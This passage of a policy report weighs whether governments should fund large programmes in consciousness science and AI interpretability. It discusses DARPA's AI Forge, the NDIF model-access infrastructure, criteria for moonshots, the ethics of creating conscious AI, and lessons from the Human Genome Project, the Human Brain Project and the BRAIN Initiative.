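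He also suggested that the agencies share the cost of public goods with foundations and companies, which might bring in money that neither would commit alone. His example was a cybersecurity fund that OpenAI had started with $1 million. He thought this was orders of magnitude too small and that NSF could help enlarge the fund. He also wanted technical leaders from industry on the panels that review proposals, because they might notice points about a project's technical viability that other reviewers would miss. Consciousness science is short of expert reviewers too, but it has no large industry to recruit them from.

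Bau and colleagues focused on infrastructure. In March 2025, while the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan, they asked for sustained funding for initiatives such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau directs. Outsiders usually need a copy of a model's parameters, the numbers set by training, to study its activations, but a company that shares them has in effect given the model away. With NDIF, researchers send their code to the computers where the model runs. The code reads and changes the activations there without copying the parameters elsewhere, and the company can monitor what researchers do and limit how much data they take out.

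The group also wanted the government to set up a working group on interpretability and control at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to write technical standards for this kind of access. It wanted NSF and the energy and defence departments to build and allocate computing power reserved for interpretability research.

The Federation of American Scientists memo also recommends that the White House name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research. This could matter more than the prizes and tax credits mentioned earlier, because the budget office could then tell agencies to follow the plan in their budget requests to Congress. The memo also recommends that agencies sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Government experts would attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the researchers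 would then look inside it for the causes and try to fix them.

The last recommendation is that agencies comparing bids account for the risk of not understanding a system by adding it to the price. A $10 million system that nobody can inspect might then lose to an $11 million one that engineers can partly explain, if officials put the expected cost of hidden faults above $1 million. Officials have no good way to calculate that cost yet, so for now they would have to rely on judgement.

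These proposals would concentrate research to very different degrees. Watney's genome-scale project would need a common aim and probably a central organisation. NDIF would give researchers a shared tool and let them choose their own questions, and a purchasing preference would let sellers choose the method. None of the three documents includes a sum, so nobody can compare the cost with the expected benefit. The people making the proposals also have interests in the outcome. Two of Bau's co-authors helped to found interpretability organisations, the start-up Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce, and Watney's institute has a research partnership with NSF. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to seek confirmation from people who would not receive the money.

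### AI Forge

The US government has adopted part of this agenda. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and their resistance to attack. DARPA and NSF, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, announced the programme in June 2026 as AI Forge. Eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies had helped choose its research challenges at a workshop that January.

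Five of the original fifteen challenges came under interpretability. In the first, DARPA asks researchers to identify which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions and predict how those mechanisms behave under stress. This would turn laboratory experiments like the one on Dallas and Austin into tools that an operator could use. The third is to automate such explanations, because experts working by hand cannot keep up with larger models. DARPA warns that automation could produce fluent but false explanations, and wants them checked constantly. The fourth extends the work to agents, AI systems that plan, use tools and update their own memory. An operator would need to know why an agent took a whole sequence of actions, which is harder than explaining a single word of output.

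The other two challenges count as interpretability only under a broad definition. In the second, researchers have no access to the model's internals and must trace failures that appear only after a long series of interactions. In the fifth, they must judge scientific results from AI systems whose knowledge exceeds that of the human experts checking the results. Both problems are worth solving, but a team could solve either without learning how a neural network works.

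Universities lead the projects. A nonprofit called Riverside Research administers the competition and a governing council picks the winners, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online portal. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge, with a main text of up to five pages. Selected teams present their ideas at a Pitch Day, and the winners get twelve months to produce results, which they demonstrate to the council. They should release their work under permissive open-source licences. Anyone could then use it, which fits the market-failure argument well.

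The entry rules require project leaders to be US citizens or permanent residents, and they bar national laboratories from taking part. A university with three good interpretability groups also has to choose among them before any outside expert has read their ideas, unless the groups can combine their work in one proposal.

The agencies' announcements give no total budget. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals reports a cap of $1.5 million per project for the first round, excluding cloud computing, which teams request separately. If DARPA makes eight awards a year at the cap, they total $12 million. If a third of that went to interpretability, it would be $4 million a year, slightly more than the $3.4 million a year estimated earlier for NIH's 17 grants on consciousness.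 The true figure could easily be twice or half that, but it would still be far below the budget of a genome project.

The US Department of Energy awarded an ordinary grant of $400,000 to a researcher at the University of Central Florida to develop methods for explaining large AI models. The proposal was one of 22 the department selected. An AI Forge project could receive almost four times as much money, along with access to computing and models that few universities could obtain themselves.

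Universities are clearly interested. DARPA's request for information drew nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* web page. But funding has been slower. In August 2026 the portal showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and in November, sixteen months after the White House published its plan, it still listed no awards. Even if some teams have won awards that the portal does not yet show, a twelve-month project that starts in January 2027 will not finish until 2028, after the years in which Amodei thought a "country of geniuses" might first appear.

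DARPA revises the challenges every six months to keep up with the technology. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second round, two of them in interpretability: detecting failures early enough to act on them, and establishing what caused them and how to correct them. The challenge on checking scientific results has moved to a new research area called AI assurance. Interpretability's share of the challenges has fallen from a third to just over a fifth, though the number of challenges in an area does not determine how much money it gets.

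Frequent revision keeps the programme from spending years on a problem that no longer matters, but it is less suitable for basic science. A doctoral student needs several years to finish a thesis, and a university may hesitate to hire staff for a topic that could be dropped from the list in the spring. The two remaining challenges also concern diagnosing failures, which is what military users want. A team studying how networks represent concepts in general would have to present its project as a step towards diagnosing failures.

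AI Forge is a managed programme with common direction and short deadlines, so it counts as a concentrated programme in this report's sense. It also meets several of the advocates' requests on a small scale, including research money from DARPA and NSF and access to powerful models. But it does not favour interpretable systems in government purchasing, and its published plans do not commit the agencies to NDIF or to a common standard for access.

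### Whether companies would do the work anyway

A strong objection is that companies already study their own models, so public money might only pay for discoveries they would have made in the same year. Amodei writes that interpretability has been central to Anthropic since it was founded, and that the company also invests in interpretability start-ups. Its researchers have planted a fault in a model and had several teams search for it, and some of those teams used interpretability tools productively. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have interpretability teams as well. A university group with $1.5 million and a year is unlikely to beat these companies at developing new methods for the largest models, because the companies can study those models whenever they like.

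Yet even Amodei considers the present effort too small. He urged other companies to put more resources into interpretability and called for many more academic and independent researchers to work on it. At the time, his company had identified over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, and he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more. A company can also move its interpretability team to another project when competition gets harder, and outsiders may not learn what it has stopped investigating.

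Public money would add most where a company gains little from doing the work or cannot do it credibly. A company can check its own explanation of its model, but a regulator would have more reason to trust a check by somebody with no product to sell. Amodei concedes a related point about Anthropic's safety reports in his 2026 essay, quoted by Ball, where he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Public money would also be useful for open tools, repeated experiments and test networks with known mechanisms, because these help every research group and give their maker little advantage. The same is true of training new researchers. Many of them may later join AI companies, but the field would still have more people.

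DARPA makes a somewhat different argument for AI Forge. It hopes to "de-risk" difficult problems by having universities show which approaches work, so that companies will then invest in them. If this succeeds, a small public programme could redirect much larger private budgets. But DARPA offers no figures to show that companies are neglecting these problems, and it has an interest in claiming that they are.

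The companies that help choose the challenges know better than anyone what they are not working on, but they also have an incentive to recommend problems they would otherwise have to pay to solve. DARPA advertises the programme to them as a chance to use the country's best university talent. Officials could reduce the risk of funding work that companies would have done anyway by asking each company, before making an award, whether it has similar work under way and when it expects to publish. The answers would not be fully reliable, but they would give the agencies some evidence that public money is adding to what companies would do themselves, which so far the agencies have mostly assumed.

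## The case against a large programme

A large programme could be the wrong way to get more research into consciousness and interpretability, even if that research could be valuable. Officials might steer a young field towards a mistaken idea. They might pay for the programme by cutting the small grants that many good ideas come from. If the research succeeded, people might use the results to do harm.

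### A goal and a way to reach it

Policy writers often use "moonshot" as a marketing term for an ambitious research programme. Mohsin (2026), in *The Science of Moonshots*, defines it more strictly and argues that a successful moonshot needs both a clear goal and a clear way to reach it. Apollo had both. The goal was to land a person on the Moon, and a man had already orbited the Earth when President Kennedy announced it, so engineers had good reason to think that time, money and organisation would be enough to finish the job. The Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate a whole human brain on a computer, had a clear goal but no clear way to reach it, and it ended without producing the simulation.

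The Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*, a newsletter on research policy, sets a stricter condition by requiring planners to know exactly how to reach the goal, as those of Apollo and the Manhattan Project supposedly did. The White House's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), a report on how the US government should fund research, draws a similar lesson from the semiconductor industry, where companies and government laboratories worked well together because "the science was understood, but the engineering had not yet been done".

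Supporters of rival theories of consciousness don't agree on what a solution would look like. A workspace theorist might be satisfied with a full account of how the brain broadcasts information. An integrated information theorist would not, because on that theory consciousness doesn't depend on what the brain computes. Nor does anyone know which experiments would settle the matter. Interpretability has a somewhat clearer goal, since Sharkey and colleagues propose a recognisable standard, predicting a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs. But researchers still disagree about how to reach it.

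If Congress gave an agency $100 million to solve consciousness, the agency would have to buy equipment, hire staff and set milestones before anyone knew which theory was right. It would concentrate on the front of the brain if it chose workspace theory, or on the back if it chose integrated information theory, which would also require paying mathematicians to work on phi. Four speakers defended four kinds of theory at the 2022 debate described earlier. If one of them was right and officials could only guess which, they would have a three in four chance of picking a wrong one. By the time they found out, the staff would have careers that depended on the choice. Researchers with separate grants may mostly be wrong as well, but no single mistake would misdirect the whole field.

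Managers' power is also harder to control without a defined endpoint. Mohsin attributes DARPA's willingness to take risks to managers who have a lot of power and must answer for reaching an endpoint. Without one, managers would still have that power, but nobody could judge whether they were using it well. They would probably report whatever they could count, such as papers, brain scans and trained autoencoders.

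A vague programme can also take on more goals as it grows. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI, had 26 challenges by July 2026. The Good Science Project agrees with the critic Dan Turner-Evans that this is too many for a moonshot, and adds that officials have since expanded the list. The same could happen to a programme whose stated aim was to understand AI.

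### Paying for tools and tests

A programme doesn't have to choose a theory, though. When the Human Genome Project started, nobody could sequence DNA quickly or cheaply enough to finish it, so the first goal, according to Mohsin, was to develop better sequencing technology. The project would have failed the strict version of the test, because its planners did not know exactly how they would finish it. They could still start because they knew what kind of tool they lacked.

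A consciousness programme could likewise pay for finer brain recordings, shared data and experiments on which several theories make different predictions. An interpretability programme could pay for test networks whose mechanisms are known in advance. Officials can check whether goals of this kind have been met. One milestone could be "publish 100 test networks, with ten kinds of mechanism, by the end of 2028", whereas "understand language models" is too vague to check.

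Work like this may not need a very large organisation. The White House report describes focused research organisations, which are nonprofit start-ups that hire engineers and career scientists to remove one obstacle and then close. It classes their work as mid-scale science, which takes tens of millions of dollars, ten to a hundred people and about five years. Several projects of that size could pursue different tools, and officials could end one without closing the others. This answers much of the objection, but partly by giving up on a single large programme.

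The answer also works better for interpretability than for consciousness. Biologists could check a new sequencing machine on DNA whose sequence they already knew, and compare its speed and price with the old one's. Researchers can check interpretability tools in much the same way, on test networks whose workings they already know. A sharper brain scanner would be useful whichever theory of consciousness is right, but researchers would still lack ground truth for a test of consciousness. Money for tools would therefore produce better data on consciousness, but not necessarily a way to tell who or what is conscious.

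The criterion has a weak basis. Mohsin acknowledges that there is little evidence on moonshots specifically, and it is easy to say after a success that the goal had been within reach. A 2025 preprint by Davis and colleagues, which Mohsin cites, offers one way to judge beforehand whether a goal is within reach, by looking for signs of approaching breakthroughs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. A funder could try this method on consciousness research before committing money. It would be less useful for interpretability, since PubMed contains little of that field's work.

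### What small laboratories could lose

A programme with an excellent goal can still do more harm than good if it replaces better research. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, collected ten neuroscientists' views on large team projects. None wanted to do without such projects, but most thought small laboratories should remain the core of the field.

Michael Stryker of the University of California, San Francisco, has been involved with the Allen Institute, a large private centre for brain research, almost since its founding. He thinks it has done something nobody else would have done. Yet he would limit projects like it to 10% of the scientific effort, because he expects most advances to come from small groups trying new things. Selmaan Chettih, a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia, would keep most of NIH's money in the traditional model and have companies and nonprofits pay for large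 teams. Joshua Sanes of Harvard is more favourable. He wants more ways to fund big science, provided that small laboratories are protected, because he too believes the best ideas start there.

Some of their worries are about the quality of the work. Jorg Grandl of Duke University fears that shifting too far towards large teams would make research less efficient and less rigorous. Luana Colloca of the University of Maryland has worked in consortia of 20 to 40 people and sometimes misses the intensity of a laboratory of two or three. Friedrich Kling, a doctoral student in London, thinks big science can "hammer down already established theories" but may stifle innovation on a small scale. By that reasoning, consciousness science is a poor candidate for a large programme because it has no established theory.

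The ten quotations may not be representative, and people who work in small laboratories have an interest in defending them. But the concern is more serious for consciousness science than for neuroscience as a whole. Stryker's 10% refers to all of science, of which even a billion-dollar project is a small part. The 17 NIH grants on consciousness came to an estimated $3.4 million a year, so a programme costing $10 million a year would be about three-quarters of the combined total. European and private money would reduce that share, but the people who ran the programme would still have great influence over what the field studied. If they chose badly, few independent groups might be left to show it.

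### The 2026 proposal to map brain connections

On 21 July 2026, the White House published its report, which gave neuroscientists a real proposal to argue about. One passage recommends "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping the connections between neurons in mammalian brains (such a map is called a connectome). The report's example is an independent team that would map the circuits for reward and motivation in several small mammals. Doctors could use the maps to study depression, addiction and autism, and AI developers might learn how brains control impulses.

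The report takes the point about AI from Marblestone and Payne's essay *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, published by Watney's Institute for Progress. They write that a complete connectome of a mouse would until recently have cost billions of dollars, but that new microscopes and software are bringing the price down to tens of millions. This is a fairly good project by Mohsin's criterion, because anyone can tell whether a map is finished and much of the technology exists. It is far less certain what people would learn from the map about depression or AI.

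Even so, several neuroscientists were uneasy about the proposal. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah welcomed large projects in principle. But he worried that programmes like this would squeeze basic science, already hit by federal cuts, until researchers could no longer simply follow their curiosity. Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa liked the idea of long-term funding for teams, but thought neuroscience still needed a great deal of basic research before it could produce treatments.

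Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, who pioneered some of the imaging methods that connectome projects depend on, objected to the emphasis on industry. He said that companies have joined the work and sped it up, but that the field began in universities when no company wanted it. If that is typical, a government that moves money from university laboratories to large missions will have less research to build missions on in twenty years. Thomas Insel, a former director of NIMH, questioned why anyone should choose between industry and universities when the country needs both.

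### Whether the money is new

Insel's question is easy to answer if Congress provides extra money, because no existing grant has to end. But if an agency has to find $20 million a year within its present budget, it must give up 50 grants of $400,000 a year. The same programme could therefore be a clear gain or a doubtful trade, depending on how the government pays for it.

Marblestone and Payne ask for an increase in NSF's budget to cover the brain mapping. In 2026, however, the budget guidance attached to the White House report encouraged agencies to give the physical sciences, computer science and engineering a larger share of research money "within budget guidance levels", which in a fixed budget leaves a smaller share for other fields. It listed neuroscience among its priorities for biology, but brain mapping was not one of its six groups of national missions, which ranged from AI and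 fusion to space. According to the Good Science Project, NSF had also lost nearly half its staff and faced an attempt to cut its budget nearly in half. Until Congress has voted the extra money, researchers have good reason to doubt a promise that a new programme won't take money from their grants.

Even a programme funded with new money would compete with existing projects for researchers. If it hired 30 experienced interpretability researchers, they would have to stop much of what they were doing, and the field could not replace them quickly. Focused research organisations avoid some of this competition by recruiting engineers who would never have applied for a university grant.

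Displacement is also not always a loss. The White House report criticises review panels for choosing the least divisive proposals and points out that a professor with a few students cannot keep a team of engineers together for years. In consciousness science, where few experiments test more than one theory, replacing some of the usual studies with a well-designed joint test might be worthwhile. This supports a modest shift in funding, but not letting one programme absorb most of the field's money.

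### How a solution could do harm

If scientists found out exactly which processes produce experience, doctors could work out which unresponsive patients are aware. But engineers could use the same findings to build machines that have those processes. Those machines might be able to suffer, and if they were software, people could copy them in enormous numbers.

The danger depends on which theory of consciousness is right. If workspace theory is correct, programmers could presumably reproduce consciousness in software. If integrated information theory is correct, building a conscious machine might require different hardware. Seth argues that only living things can be conscious. If he is right, suffering software is not a realistic prospect. A funder would have to decide how careful to be before knowing which theory is true.

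In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He holds that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, and that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Evolution has already produced suffering in vast numbers of animals, and he warns that machines might cause a second "explosion" of it, possibly an irreversible one. Nobody can calculate how large this risk is, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness or an account of suffering that applies to every kind of hardware. He considers it unethical to take such a risk without being able to calculate it.

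The ban would allow a good deal of consciousness science. Metzinger wants more research on what suffering is, and he would shorten, extend or refine the ban depending on the results. He argues that a system must meet certain conditions to suffer. For instance, it must be conscious and have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own. An engineer who prevented any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. But Metzinger admits that the research needed to avoid artificial suffering might be what first creates it, and that cruel people could misuse a good theory of suffering.

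In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments restrict funding for projects that explicitly aim to create conscious AI, and possibly for related work such as giving machines models of themselves. They would still support tests for consciousness and surveys of what experts and the public believe. A ban might well be popular, since 61.5% of US adults in a 2023 survey they cite favoured banning the development of sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel pleasure or pain. But they most fear that people will create conscious AI and wrongly believe it feels nothing. They want the tests because a ban on deliberate attempts would do little to prevent this.

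### Rules for risky research

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, reject the moratorium because companies may create conscious systems without trying to. They cite the Perceiver, a neural network design that has some elements of a global workspace although its designers did not intend to build one. If conscious systems can arise in the same way, stopping consciousness research would leave the risk in place and make it harder to notice. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) adds that companies cannot be expected to give up a profitable line of work on their own.

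Knowledge of what consciousness requires could also help engineers avoid it. If a certain process is necessary for experience, a company could build useful systems without it. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes networks that no present or future theory could count as conscious. That is a very strong claim, because researchers have over 200 approaches to consciousness and may think of others. A network that no leading theory counts as conscious would be a more modest achievement, but still useful.

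Butlin and Lappas would therefore allow the research under five principles. Organisations should prioritise preventing the mistreatment of conscious AI and understanding its risks and benefits. They should build systems that may be conscious only if the work contributes significantly to those aims and they take effective steps to limit suffering, for example by running few copies and not releasing them to the public. They should advance gradually, study each system before building the next, and consult outside experts on whether to continue.

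Under the other two principles, organisations should share their findings but withhold details that would let irresponsible groups build conscious machines. They should also admit how uncertain the subject is, and avoid promising conscious AI or ruling it out. Butlin and Lappas object to the mission statement "Our mission is to solve consciousness" because it could present conscious AI as a prize and start a race. A government that used such a slogan to promote a large programme would take the same risk.

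Butlin and Lappas wrote the principles for organisations to adopt voluntarily, but they also suggest that funders could require them. A public programme could make the principles a condition of every grant, which is an advantage over leaving the research to whoever chooses to do it. But the principles would be hard to apply. Butlin and Lappas concede that nobody can accurately quantify the benefits and drawbacks that organisations are supposed to weigh. A theory of consciousness that emerges over many years from published brain studies is also much harder to withhold than the design of a finished machine. And Lappas works for Conscium, a company that studies machine consciousness, so he has a stake in keeping the research legal.

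Research on possibly conscious machines also risks harming them. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* points out that scientists may have to run a potentially harmful test to find out whether a system is conscious, and would learn only afterwards that it had needed protection. Butlin and Lappas recommend borrowing from animal research, where scientists replace animals with other subjects if they can, use fewer of them and change procedures to reduce harm. This lowers the number of possible victims, but no funder's rule can remove the risk entirely while the experiments continue.

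### When interpretability makes models more capable

Interpretability could also do harm by helping companies build more powerful AI sooner, which would leave less time to learn how to check it. Engineers who discover why a model makes mistakes in long calculations can correct the fault, and if they find parts of the network that contribute nothing, they can remove them to make the model cheaper to run. Amodei hoped that interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, which suggests that at least one company expects the research to improve its products. Butlin and Lappas see a similar risk in consciousness research, which may show people how to give AI systems useful new abilities.

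A public programme would make things worse if it sped up the arrival of the models that most need reliable diagnosis by more than it sped up the diagnosis itself. Suppose it makes reliable diagnosis available 12 months earlier and brings those models forward by three months. The period in which people use the models without reliable diagnosis becomes nine months shorter. If the two figures are reversed, it becomes nine months longer. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet supply real ones with confidence.

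A funder can still make the better outcome more likely by favouring work that companies tend to neglect because it does less for a model's performance, such as test networks, repeated experiments and independent checks of safety claims. Whether to publish openly is a harder choice, because licences like AI Forge's spread the benefits but would also give any gain in capability to every developer at once.

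### Studying why people see consciousness in AI

Some researchers would put part of the effort into a question that is easier to answer. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, considers it impossible for now to establish whether AI systems are conscious, because scientists have no accepted theory to apply. She recommends more research on why people believe that AI systems are conscious and how the belief affects them. She calls a question tractable if available methods are reasonably certain to give a clear answer. Psychologists can measure what people believe by asking them, without needing a separate way to detect experience.

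The belief that AI is sentient is already fairly common. About 20% of US adults in a representative survey thought that sentient AI existed, and 26.8% of those surveyed in 2023 supported legal rights for AI. Fernandez and colleagues also cite a 2023 poll by another organisation in which only 5% thought some existing AI was sentient, so wording and sampling probably affect the results a good deal. Comșa expects public perception to influence laws and products whatever scientists conclude, as public fears have influenced policy on nuclear power and genetically modified food.

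Researchers have begun to study why people see chatbots as conscious. In a 2026 study that Comșa describes, Kang and colleagues asked a small group of people in Korea to rate how likely a chatbot was to be conscious, based on samples of its conversation. Ratings were higher when the chatbot reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and lower when it displayed a lot of knowledge. The last result is surprising because people usually see competence as a human quality. Larger studies in several countries could show whether it is reliable, and developers could then avoid features that mislead vulnerable users.

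Experiments can also test how believing an AI is conscious affects people. Butlin and Lappas expect people who believe this to trust the AI more and follow its suggestions more readily. Comșa cites a 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues in which people who attributed consciousness to an AI were less willing to take its advice. Both may be right, but about different kinds of advice or different users. Psychologists could test this by giving people the same advice from chatbots that seem more or less conscious and recording whether they follow it.

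Comșa accepts the objection that a machine's suffering, if it has any, does not depend on whether people notice it. She wants research on how people perceive AI to complement work on actual consciousness, not replace it. A survey finding that a fifth of the public believes AI is sentient would not show whether they are right. Research on perceptions is also relatively cheap. Psychologists could do most of it with ordinary grants, and governments could fund it now without first deciding whether to create a large programme.

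## What past programmes and studies of science funding show

Advocates and critics of large programmes both cite earlier ones. Watney wanted a Human Genome Project for AI, while Mohsin used the Human Brain Project as a warning. A third programme, the US BRAIN Initiative, spread its money over many grants. The three differed greatly in what they promised and who ran them.

| | Human Genome Project | Human Brain Project | BRAIN Initiative (NIH part) |
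|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Read the sequence of human DNA | Build computing infrastructure for brain research and ultimately emulate the brain | Develop tools for studying brain cells and circuits |
| Dates | 1990–2003 | 2013–2023 | 2014 to the present |
| Public cost | About $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | €607 million from the EU | About $2.45 billion in the budget years 2022–2026 alone |
| Direction | Two US agencies with foreign partners | One consortium, at first under central control | Ten NIH institutes choosing among peer-reviewed proposals |
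| Result | A nearly complete sequence, ahead of schedule | Brain atlases, models and a data platform, but not the detailed simulation of the human brain it had aimed for | Cell atlases and research tools, with no fixed endpoint |

Nobody knows what would have happened without the programmes, so these cases can't show how much the money sped up science. Statistical studies of papers and grants cover far more research, but most also have trouble separating cause from correlation.

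### The Human Genome Project

In October 1990, NIH and the US Department of Energy began a project to read the human genome, a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. They planned for 15 years and $3 billion, and declared the project complete in April 2003. The National Human Genome Research Institute, the NIH branch that led the agency's share of the work, puts the cost at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, which includes new technology, work on other organisms and research on ethics. About 8% of the sequence was still missing because it was too repetitive for the technology of the time. Another group of scientists filled in the rest in 2022.

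Managers of the Human Genome Project always knew roughly how many letters of DNA remained, and they could check quality against a standard of no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Scientists also practised on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a tiny worm, before they sequenced most of the human one, so if the methods had failed, they would have failed early and at relatively little cost. In 1996 the leading laboratories agreed to release new sequences within 24 hours, so other biologists could use the data years before the project ended.

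It is harder to say how much the Human Genome Project sped up the sequencing of the genome. In 1998 the company Celera announced that it would sequence the genome itself within three years. The public project then brought its own schedule forward, and both groups published drafts in February 2001. Some of the speed was therefore due to competition. Celera also used the public data, so its success does not show what companies would have done without the government.

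There is better evidence that public ownership of the results mattered. Celera charged for access to the genes it had sequenced first, until the public project sequenced them as well. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start and estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. Interpretability could face the same problem, since AI companies may make discoveries first and keep them private. Public funding can then be useful even if it does not produce discoveries any earlier.

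### The Human Brain Project

The neuroscientist Henry Markram had been promoting a simulated brain for years before the EU agreed to fund one. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* recounts a 2009 talk in which he gave his mission as building "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". In its later application for EU funding, the consortium proposed to build computing infrastructure for brain researchers around the world and "ultimately" to emulate the brain's computational abilities. Engineers can tell whether a data platform works, but scientists have no agreed test for whether a program has emulated a brain.

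The project started in October 2013. In July 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the European Commission to evaluate its governance and scientific approach, and to appoint an independent steering committee. The project's board agreed to mediation that September. A committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project reported in March 2015, seventeen months after the project began. Among other things, it told the consortium to choose concrete objectives it could achieve in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities and describe its mission accurately.

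The committee also wanted the project to integrate research on cognition and to spend part of its budget on open calls for outside scientists. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) reports that the consortium accepted all the recommendations. It changed its leadership, gave more people a say in decisions and narrowed its goals. But the early quarrel continued to divide the field.

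The project eventually involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions and produced over 3,000 publications. Its human brain atlas contains more than 200 maps of individual areas, and its data platform, EBRAINS, is still running. In one of its most promising results, which nobody had planned, researchers built computer models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures begin. A trial of the method in France was expected to include 356 patients, but its results were not yet available when the assessment was written in July 2024.

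Pipa and colleagues, five experts who had followed the project for years, assessed it for the Commission, which had funded it. Their summary is full of praise, and they note that the project exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it. They are more critical in the detailed chapters, where they judged that the early research on cognition produced no major breakthroughs, mainly because the teams made little use of the resources around them. They also found the work on AI fragmented, and hospitals and researchers have made only limited use of the project's first platform for clinical data. They did not estimate what European neuroscientists would have achieved with €607 million in ordinary grants, so their assessment can't settle whether concentrating the money was worthwhile.

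### What the Human Brain Project gave consciousness research

Most of the project's papers on conscious awareness came after the reorganisation. For one of the project's six final demonstrations, researchers used simplified models to simulate whole brains in the waking state and under different anaesthetics. They also compared how synchronised brain activity was in mice, monkeys and humans, and attributed the differences to the longer distances that signals travel in larger brains. Simulations like these can help explain how a drug that acts on single receptors changes the state of the whole brain. Researchers can learn much less from them about the contents of experience, and Pipa and colleagues acknowledge that the project's virtual brains cannot yet represent processes such as cognition.

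A measure of brain complexity has more immediate uses. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into a patient's cortex, record the electrical response from the scalp and calculate how far a computer can compress the recording. The recording compresses poorly when the patient is awake, because the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. It compresses well in deep sleep or under many anaesthetics, because the response stays local or repeats a simple pattern.

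Casarotto and colleagues tested the measure in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016). They set a threshold using 150 people who could say, either at the time or after waking, whether they had been having experiences. Then they examined patients with severe brain injuries. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show small but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the threshold. So did 9 of 43 patients diagnosed as vegetative. Those nine may have had experiences that no bedside examination could detect, but the measure can't confirm this because it was calibrated on people who could report.

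Members of the Milan group behind this research took part in the Human Brain Project, which supported further work on brain complexity. But Casali and colleagues had published the original index in August 2013, two months before the project began. The project therefore helped develop the measure but did not originate the idea. The development work did not require a detailed brain simulation.

### The BRAIN Initiative and its shrinking budget

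The American programme's stated goals were more modest. President Obama announced it in 2013, and its NIH part has concentrated on tools and data that any neuroscientist can use. Scientists propose projects in response to published calls. Peer reviewers score the proposals, and officials choose among the good ones according to the initiative's priorities. Some of the money goes to large consortia, one of which published an atlas in 2023 describing more than 3,000 types of human brain cell.

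This arrangement falls between investigator grants and a concentrated programme. NIH did not have to commit to one theory of the brain or one laboratory's plan. But the initiative as a whole has no defined endpoint, so nobody can say whether it is on schedule.

The BRAIN Initiative's size did not protect it from cuts either. Its budget rose from $620 million in 2022 to $680 million in 2023, then fell 53% in two years, to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 had set temporary supplements for each year in advance. When the supplement jumped to $450 million in 2023, Congress cut the initiative's regular funding by $238 million. The supplement then shrank on schedule, but Congress did not restore the regular funding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports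 that brain research and precision medicine together lost $280 million in this way in 2025.

Congress raised the initiative's budget to $429 million for 2026, according to SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). But $195 million of that was the last of the temporary money. Without it, the initiative would have about $234 million a year, roughly a third of what it had in 2023. Supporters have asked Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain it, The Transmitter reports.

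A laboratory can survive losing one grant if it has others, but when dozens of laboratories depend on one programme, a single vote to cut it can damage them all. The risk would be especially high for a consciousness programme, because researchers in that field have few other public sources of funding.

### Do small teams make the bigger discoveries?

The best-known statistical argument for small-scale science comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a 2019 study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a measure called the disruption index:

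D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Among later papers, F is the number that cite a given paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. D is close to 1 when later papers cite the paper but not the work it built on, in which case it has probably replaced that work. D is negative when later papers usually cite the two together, in which case the paper has extended earlier research.

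Wu and colleagues found that papers by smaller teams ranked higher for disruption, with a drop of about 70 percentiles as teams grew from one author to fifty. Differences in subject explained part of the drop, but most of it remained when they compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes, so it was not simply due to original people preferring to work alone. Evans told the University of Chicago that funders should act like venture capitalists and support many smaller, largely disconnected efforts.

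His advice goes further than the evidence, which is about the size of the team that writes a paper. A large programme can contain many such teams. The Human Brain Project's 500 researchers published in many separate groups, some of them quite small. The sociologist John Walsh also pointed out in The Conversation that the effect appears between one and ten authors. The finding could help a laboratory head decide how many people to put on a project, but it is of little use to a government deciding whether to fund fifty laboratories separately or together.

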